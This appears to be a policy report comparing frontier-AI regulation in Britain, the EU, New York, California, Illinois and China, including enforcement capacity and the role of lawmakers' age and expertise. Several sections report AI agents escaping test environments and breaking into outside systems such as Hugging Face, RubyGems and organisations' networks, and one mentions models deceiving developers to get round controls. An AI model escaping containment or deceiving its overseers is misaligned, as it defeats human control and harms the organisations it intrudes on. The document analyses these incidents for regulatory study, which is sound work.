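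The G20 summit in Manchester is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost five years after ChatGPT's launch. G20 agreements do not bind their members, and Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The one bill that Burnham promised alongside the compact covers cybersecurity. It would extend to data centres and IT providers and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not regulate how developers build or release models. The business committee had already warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

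A cyberattack had just forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline, and Burnham said that AI tools had helped the attackers. The attack gave him a reason to speak when he did, but it doesn't explain why he put an international agreement ahead of a British law.

### Does age or training explain the difference?

Sunak was 43 during the Bletchley summit. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, taken a business degree at Stanford and worked in finance. Starmer was 61 when he took office and had been a barrister and head of the Crown Prosecution Service. Burnham, who is 56, studied English at Cambridge and has spent nearly all his career in politics, most recently as mayor of Greater Manchester.

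Age explains little here. Sunak, the youngest of the three prime ministers, preferred testing to legislation. Starmer, the oldest, promised a law but didn't introduce one, and their successor has so far not introduced one either. Sunak's time at Stanford, close to Silicon Valley, may have made him more receptive to the company leaders he met in 2023. But if training determined policy, Starmer, a lawyer, should have been the most likely of the three to pass a law.

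Their situations explain more. Sunak could set up an institute with money and a few appointments, whereas passing a law would have taken time in Parliament and a fight with the companies. All three also needed American firms to cooperate with AISI, and after September 2026 Burnham knew that the US government could interrupt that cooperation. This may have made a British law look risky, though none of them has given that as a reason. Sunak's argument for waiting has weakened, because AISI has now supplied three years of the evidence he wanted.

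### The four facts

The three prime ministers were between 43 and 61 when they set policy, and none had technical training. Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, has had a seat at the Cabinet table since Burnham gave him one in 2026.

Britain's leaders could call on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, as well as the National Cyber Security Centre and GCHQ. AISI could test frontier models before release, which nobody who works for Congress can do.

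AISI has no legal authority to demand access to a model or delay its release. Parliament could grant such powers to AISI or to a new regulator, but had not done so by early December 2026.

Britain's response lag so far has therefore been the same as Congress's, at 48 months from ChatGPT's launch and a little over four months from OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. Enforcement has not begun. The government built expertise much faster, and had a permanent testing institute within a year of ChatGPT's launch.

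## The EU AI Act and its enforcers

The European Union began with a law, whereas Britain set up a testing institute and has yet to pass a law for it to enforce. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act for all 27 member states on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's launch. Every later step has a firm date, so the Act is a good measure of how fast a legislature can move on AI.

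### A draft without general-purpose models

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and placed few requirements on most others. That works for software with one purpose, but a model that can write poems, computer code and legal letters has many, and the draft had no rules for companies that build such models.

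National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, had started work on this gap before ChatGPT. In December 2022, six days after its launch, they agreed that some of the high-risk rules should also cover general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to settle the details later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, and France had its own promising developer, Mistral.

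Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of models that could pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the original US FRONTIER Act.

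| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 19 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| Duties begin for model developers | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| First formal information requests | 24 August 2026 | 64 | 45 |

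The EU had a law in force 20 months after ChatGPT's release, but the law did not bind any developer of frontier models until 12 months later. Lawmakers chose that delay to give companies time to prepare, and they added another year before the Commission could punish anyone.

The EU AI Act was proposed in 2021 and took more than three years to pass. But because the bill was already moving through Parliament when ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers could add rules for models to it, and those rules went from Parliament's proposal to law in under 14 months. Congress had no such bill to amend, and after 48 months it still has no rule for models.

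### Eight months to postpone

The high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 draft, still don't apply. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both in a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

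Lawmakers explained the delay in the opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards setting out how companies could comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. These are failures of state capacity, because the politicians had made their decision in 2024 but the organisations that had to carry it out were not ready.

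The EU took 39 months to pass the Act and about eight to pass an amendment postponing part of it. The two times are not directly comparable, because the amendment was far narrower and had a deadline. The amendment also tightened the law in one respect, by banning apps that make intimate images of people without their consent. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

### What the AI Office can do to a developer

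The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Developers must tell the office when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but they do not need its approval before release. If the office has doubts, it starts with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which remain its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

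*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three stronger powers that the office has had since August 2026 and can use if talking doesn't work. Under Article 91 it can demand documents, such as a developer's risk assessments. If those are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can then order the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or in the worst case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

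The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for developers that withhold information or access, as Mondaq reports. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for these offences, but Mondaq attributes that figure to a separate article about AI systems.

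The Commission imposes these fines itself. Under the EU's data protection law, 27 national regulators impose fines, some with few staff, and Christoph thinks this slowed enforcement.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to accompany the Act. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, turn the Act's general duties into specific steps. Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it obeys the law. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must prove compliance some other way, and the Commission has said they can expect more requests for information. By contrast, the accord that technology leaders signed at the White House in September 2026 is not backed by any law.

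Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while Musk's company signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Signatories to the safety chapter promise to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to report cyber incidents.

### The unit that watches frontier models

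A3, one of the AI Office's six units, oversees the most capable models. Counts of its staff range from 36, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), to "over 40", in a parliamentary answer quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). A Commission official told Soares in July that the unit had 38 people and the whole office 145. Some articles still give an older figure of 125 for the office. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

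The unit had no permanent head from the office's creation in June 2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole office, filled in while the unit did some of its most important work, helping to produce the code of practice and beginning to supervise developers. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the office had still not filled it a year later, according to Bertuzzi (2025). By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

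The new head of A3, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades' experience of EU digital policy, including mobile roaming charges and research funding. He has no direct experience in AI safety, according to a Politico report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal. That is less worrying than the long vacancy. A head of unit mostly has to set priorities, get decisions through the Commission and know which specialists to believe, and a scientist who has spent 20 years in Brussels may do this better than a machine-learning researcher who has just arrived. His inexperience would be a problem if his specialists disagreed about a model and he had to choose quickly.

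Keeping specialists is the harder problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job advertisements in 2025 with salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so the pay is good by the standards of most European employers, but rigid pay scales prevent the office from raising an offer to win a particular candidate. Britain exempted AISI from such limits. Recruits must also be EU citizens, the office faces informal pressure to balance nationalities, and hiring takes so many months that some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. At least two members of the office moved to AISI in 2025.

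Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the present size of A3. Even with the 34 people in the office's regulation and compliance unit, the total would have to more than double. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), wanted at least 200 people in those two units. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

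Whether 38 people are too few depends on how many companies they watch. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the handful of developers with the most capable models. If there are ten, the unit has almost four people for each, which is enough to read documents carefully and follow up, but probably not to independently test every new model as well. The office can hire outside experts for only some of that testing. The Omnibus also gave the office sole responsibility for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, which presumably include most popular chatbots.

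### The first requests

The AI Office almost certainly first used its powers on Monday 24 August 2026, when it sent information requests to AI developers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed this the same day.

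In October, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that one set of requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and another, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 more. The first set covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients.

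If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

These questions were mostly routine. Harder ones came in October, about the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission before telling the public. The AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and made formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

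On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. A formal case would be the first under the Act's rules for models.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

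The Act exempts research, testing and development, which would complicate any case because both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping. Four MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agree that testing is outside the law and call this one of several "legislative gaps".

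The Commission sees no gap in the Act. An official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports the Commission's statement that duties to control systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

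No court has ruled, so neither side can be sure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. That favours Scannell, because a model that has escaped from a test is hard to describe as a product on sale. But a duty to prevent loss of control would mean little if it began only after release, since a developer should find out whether it can contain a model long before then. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the break-ins as evidence that the companies' risk assessments were poor. It could then punish the companies for poor planning without claiming to regulate the test.

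In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission later admitted OpenAI had not sent a report that the Act requires. The Commission could not have fined the company at that time.

### Outdated, or ready in time?

Critics can argue that the Act fell behind the technology before it applied. The 2021 draft omitted general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. The high-risk rules will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Lawyers could not agree whether the law covered the agents' misbehavior. This is a fairly clear case of the pacing problem, and more expert politicians might not have avoided it. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the 2021 draft, was an engineer who had run two large technology companies.

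The opposite argument is that lawmakers were right to write rules for dangers that had not yet happened, including loss of control, which many people in 2023 thought too speculative for a statute. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, less than two weeks before the Commission's powers began. Politicians in Washington and London responded by proposing laws, but officials in Brussels already had one, and within three months they were making formal demands about the incident that the companies could not lawfully ignore.

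The second argument is stronger for general-purpose models, where acting early helped because the law was flexible. Lawmakers wrote those rules late in the legislative process, in general terms, and left the detail to a code that the Commission can revise without a new law. This resembles the remedies Gary Marchant recommended for slow legislation. The high-risk rules instead depended on detailed technical standards, and were delayed when those standards were late.

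But powers alone don't vindicate the Act, and it didn't stop anything in the summer of 2026. Soares reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed that their models got into outside systems during tests. All three had signed the code. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained at the end of July that Europe's response "has been silence". Since then the office has asked questions, but no one has announced that it has ordered a company to change anything.

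The EU may also hesitate for political reasons. Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that an EU official, speaking anonymously to AFP, said the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The same official admitted that Europe could again have to wait for access to a new model. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos. The EU's AI Office can now demand access, but if Washington forbids a company to give it, the company must break either US or EU law, and the EU's main sanction would deprive its own citizens of the model.

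Benifei says the Act gives the AI Office enough power over models on the market and that the Commission must now supply the staff and the political backing. Even with both, the first fine is likely to be years away. The Commission enforces a similar law on large online platforms, and it took two years to fine X after opening its first case against the company in December 2023. At that pace, a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029.

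### The four facts

When the Act entered into force in August 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was 65 and Breton was 69. She had trained as a doctor and he as an engineer. Parliament's two lead negotiators were younger, and both had studied law. Benifei was 38 and Dragoș Tudorache was in his late forties. Virkkunen, who now oversees enforcement, is 54 and used to be a journalist.

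The Commission can call on a lead scientific adviser, a panel of 60 independent experts, and the AI Office's staff of about 145, roughly 38 of whom work in the unit for the most capable models.

The AI Office has legal authority to demand information and access to a model, order changes, fine a developer up to 3% of turnover, and take a model off the EU market. It cannot require approval before release, and its authority over models still in testing is disputed.

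The first EU rule that bound developers of frontier models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the first formal request for information came almost 13 months later. Sixteen months after the duties began, the Commission had not yet announced a fine or a corrective order against any of those developers. The EU already had a binding rule when OpenAI made its admission about Hugging Face, so the response lag counted from that event was zero.

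## State laws in New York, California and Illinois

Like the EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules for frontier AI developers. California's law took effect in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws have much the same content, but only one of their main sponsors had technical training, so comparing them is a rough test of what an expert legislator adds.

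Alex Bores was 34 when he introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in the state Assembly. He has a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning. He worked for the data company Palantir and later for a start-up that used early versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a lawyer, wrote California's SB 53 and was 54 when he introduced it. The sponsors of Illinois's SB 315 were Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a former teacher, and Representative Daniel Didech, a lawyer.

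### California: a veto, a report and a milder bill

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, was much stricter than the law he eventually passed. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to outside audits, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology.

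Newsom then set up a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the mathematical physicist Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January with only two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. The state Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. He added the safety duties in July, after the experts reported, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

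The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law sets no standard for how safe a framework must make a model, so a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it doesn't break this requirement.

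Wiener made substantial concessions to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Risk assessments of models that developers use only internally now go to state officials confidentially. The attorney general also lost the power to change which developers the law covers, so any change now requires another law.

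Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. Wiener therefore had plenty of technical advice without having the training himself.

### New York: an expert's bill in three versions

Bores modelled the RAISE Act on SB 1047. He told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, 2025) that he wrote a draft in August 2024, sent it to all the major developers, and revised it after several rounds of their comments. He said his degree meant he "wasn't intimidated in diving into the issues". He also told City & State (*Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations*, 2025) that his years in the industry taught him that people sometimes write rules nobody can comply with.

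Bores's background in machine learning probably influenced one clause in the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill as he introduced it in March 2025. The clause covers distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model needs far less computing power, so a rule based only on computing power would miss it, but the bill counted it as a frontier model. A developer or an outside expert may have suggested the clause, but a sponsor with a machine-learning degree would have understood immediately why it was needed.

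The clause did not survive, and neither did most of the bill's stronger provisions.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Covers distilled models | Yes | Only if distillation cost over $5 million | No specific rule |
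| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of the cost of computing used in training | $10 million | $1 million |

For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing to train its frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $1 million.

Both houses passed the June version on 12 June 2025, 14 weeks after Bores introduced the bill. The governor, Kathy Hochul, signed it only on 19 December, after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to the bill imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity". Bores's bill had begun as a version of a different Wiener bill, but the amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced its text with one closely based on Wiener's SB 53.

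New York's law is still stronger than California's in some respects. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A new developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

The amendments also narrowed what counts as an incident. The June text of the New York State Assembly bill covered a model doing something no user had asked for, if this showed a greater risk of critical harm. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), is close to California's. If nobody is killed or injured and no catastrophe follows, an escape counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic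 risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify, though it would have fitted the June text more easily.

### Illinois: the audits come back

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It closely follows the New York and California laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York.

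Bores and Wiener both proposed audits and then dropped them, but two Illinois sponsors without technical backgrounds got audits into law. They had help from Anthropic, which backed the bill early and publicly praised both sponsors, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. They could also start from text that New York and California had already negotiated with the industry.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a poor framework. Even so, outside audits make it harder for a company to publish a good framework and ignore it.

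### What the bill cost Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political group that wants lighter AI rules, named Bores's campaign for a Manhattan seat in Congress as its first target. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group spent about $8 million against him. One $1 million advertisement attacked his work at Palantir, part of the career that gave him his expertise, and called him a hypocrite for now wanting AI guardrails, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Bores said he had left Palantir over its work for the US immigration enforcement agency.

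Groups that favour AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

It is hard to blame the defeat on the industry's money. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, though other groups also spent heavily on the race. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Voters also had other concerns. AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a national survey of more than 6,000 people. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin has an interest in that explanation, but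 the attacks certainly brought Bores attention.

Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and his name comes right after Bores's on the version that passed, but Leading the Future did not target him. This suggests that the group was punishing Bores for leading on the bill, not for his expertise or even his views. Adam Kovacevich, the technology lobbyist, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians.

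Bores warned that the campaign would deter other lawmakers, according to Newsday (2026). The Illinois legislature still passed SB 315 while the contest was under way. Wiener came first with 41% in the June primary for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress (Rodríguez, 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate the same month. But these examples would not include legislators who were deterred from introducing a bill.

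### What predicted earlier state laws

The best-known statistical study of state AI laws, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), covers an earlier period. It found 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law, and estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law varied with its economy, politics and other conditions.

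States were less likely to act when unemployment or inflation was high. The researchers think legislators feared that voters would see an AI law as a threat to jobs. But they used the national inflation rate, which takes only a handful of values over the whole period. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short, so its link to inaction may have had little to do with how voters saw AI.

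States where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt a law, although this result was only weakly significant. Party mattered more in individual votes on consumer protection bills, such as those against discriminatory algorithms. The estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. Members of the committee responsible for such a bill were also more likely to support it. They may have known the subject better, or joined the committee because they already cared about it.

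In Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), a podcast interview, Parinandi called the study "already dated" because its data end in 2022. The bills mostly covered uses of AI such as hiring and facial recognition, not frontier models. The analysis of votes included each legislator's party, ideology, chamber and committee, but not age or education. Heonuk Ha's newer research on AI bills in Congress, covered in the same podcast, also emphasises party and finds Democrats more active. The effect of a legislator's training on AI law therefore still has to be judged largely from case studies.

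### One engineer and three laws

New York's law had a sponsor with technical training, but California's law came first and only Illinois requires audits. This is fairly good evidence that a state can pass a frontier AI law without an expert sponsor, and it suggests that a sponsor's technical training doesn't make a large difference to how early or how strict the law is.

Comparing the three laws gives only weak evidence that Bores's expertise was useless, because each law borrowed from the others. Illinois's sponsors may have needed less expertise because Bores and Wiener had already worked through the details. Bores's knowledge also seems to have shaped his early drafts more than the final law, which depended on what Hochul would sign. A better test would compare many bills by sponsors with and without technical training, and follow each one from its first draft to the governor's decision.

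The laws also don't show whether expertise had an effect separate from party, because Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states. Parinandi and colleagues would have predicted that pattern.

The effect of age is also hard to isolate. Bores is about 20 years younger than Wiener, and they wrote similar bills. Bores told City & State that some young people have old ideas and some experienced legislators have new ones. According to the California State Senate, after the Hugging Face break-in Bores, Wiener and Didech jointly called on AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent checks.

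### The four facts

Bores was 34 and Wiener 54 when they introduced their bills, and only Bores had technical training. The governors were older. Newsom was 57 when he signed SB 53, Hochul 67 when she signed the RAISE Act, and Pritzker 61 when he signed SB 315. Newsom came from the wine and restaurant business, and Hochul and Pritzker have law degrees.

California's legislators could draw on the expert group's report and on advocacy groups, while Bores relied on his own training and on comments from developers and academics. California's justice department expected to need eight new staff to enforce the state's law, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists. New York is setting up its own office, and Illinois will rely partly on auditors whom the developers hire. Neither California's law nor New York's creates a state body to test frontier models.

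The states have legal authority to make developers publish frameworks and report incidents, and to fine those that don't comply. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. None of the three laws lets officials block a model's release because it is dangerous, and Congress could still override all three.

California's rules took effect in January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's launch and five months after the EU's rules, and the state's attorney general has been able to seek fines since then. New York's and Illinois's rules will take effect in January 2027, 49 months after the launch, and neither state can seek fines before then. When OpenAI made its admission about Hugging Face, California's rules were already in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that would take effect a little over five months later.

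## China's AI rules and who makes them

China's first rules for chatbots took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, under a leader who was 70 at the time, compared with 37 months for California's rules for AI developers. China's speed seems to contradict the worry that older politicians respond slowly to AI, but the strength of this evidence depends on what the rules cover and who wrote them.

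### Four months from draft to rule

China was regulating some uses of AI before ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had led work on rules for algorithms that recommend content and for "deep synthesis", meaning images, sound and text that AI generates or alters. Officials signed the deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT's launch (Sheehan, 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*). On paper these rules covered most generative AI, but the CAC had written them with deepfakes in mind and decided that chatbots needed separate rules.

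The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final text on 10 July with six other agencies, including the science and public security ministries. The measures took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft, which was fast even for China.

| Rules on | Draft | Final text | In effect | Months from draft to effect |
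|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labels on AI-made content | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Human-like companion services | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | 7 |

The generative AI rules became much milder between the draft and the final text, according to Sun and Zeng in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The draft required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate and objective, which is practically impossible for a model that learns from millions of websites. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve the data. It also drops fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) and a ban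 on profiling users from what they type, and it exempts organisations that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

A few provisions became stricter. Inspectors can demand the training data and algorithms themselves, while the draft required only descriptions. Sun and Zeng think feedback from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and from legal experts, probably explains many of the changes.

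Baidu, one of the first companies to win approval, opened its chatbot to the public on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect.

### What the rules govern

A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. By the end of October 2026, the CAC had registered 1,245 generative AI services and 955 applications that run on already registered models, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

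The tests mostly concern what a chatbot will talk about, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. Since November 2025, companies have had to check that at least 96% of their training data is "safe" and that the chatbot refuses at least 95% of the prompts likely to draw forbidden answers. Unsafe material includes violence and discrimination, but also anything that undermines state power. The figures come from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by the Kyrgyz news site 24.KG in *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*.

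The labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2026). AI-made material online must carry a visible label and hidden data that lets the authorities trace its origin.

China's 2026 rules on companion services apply to chatbots that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Companies must remind users to take a break after two hours and intervene when someone seems to be in severe distress. Children under 14 need a parent's consent. A service with a million registered users, or 100,000 active in a month, must submit a safety assessment, according to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* (2026).

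### How far they reach severe risks

The 2023 measures exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so they would probably not cover an escape during testing, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Chinese officials do take such dangers seriously. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 covered the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A second version, issued a year later, added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Neither version is binding, though Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, think the second could preview future standards and regulations.

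In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. A mandatory national standard for the safety of agents is still being drafted, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese models have this problem as well as American ones. In August a model from Moonshot got round the controls of a test environment at Britain's AISI.

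China's closest thing to a binding rule on dangerous models is an export control. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them AI-related, to a list of restricted exports. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exports of AI that is highly capable of escaping test environments or copying itself. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of models with at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and models in the top ten of a major ranking. The ministries have not yet adopted the proposal, but companies have had to register such exports since the day it was announced, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

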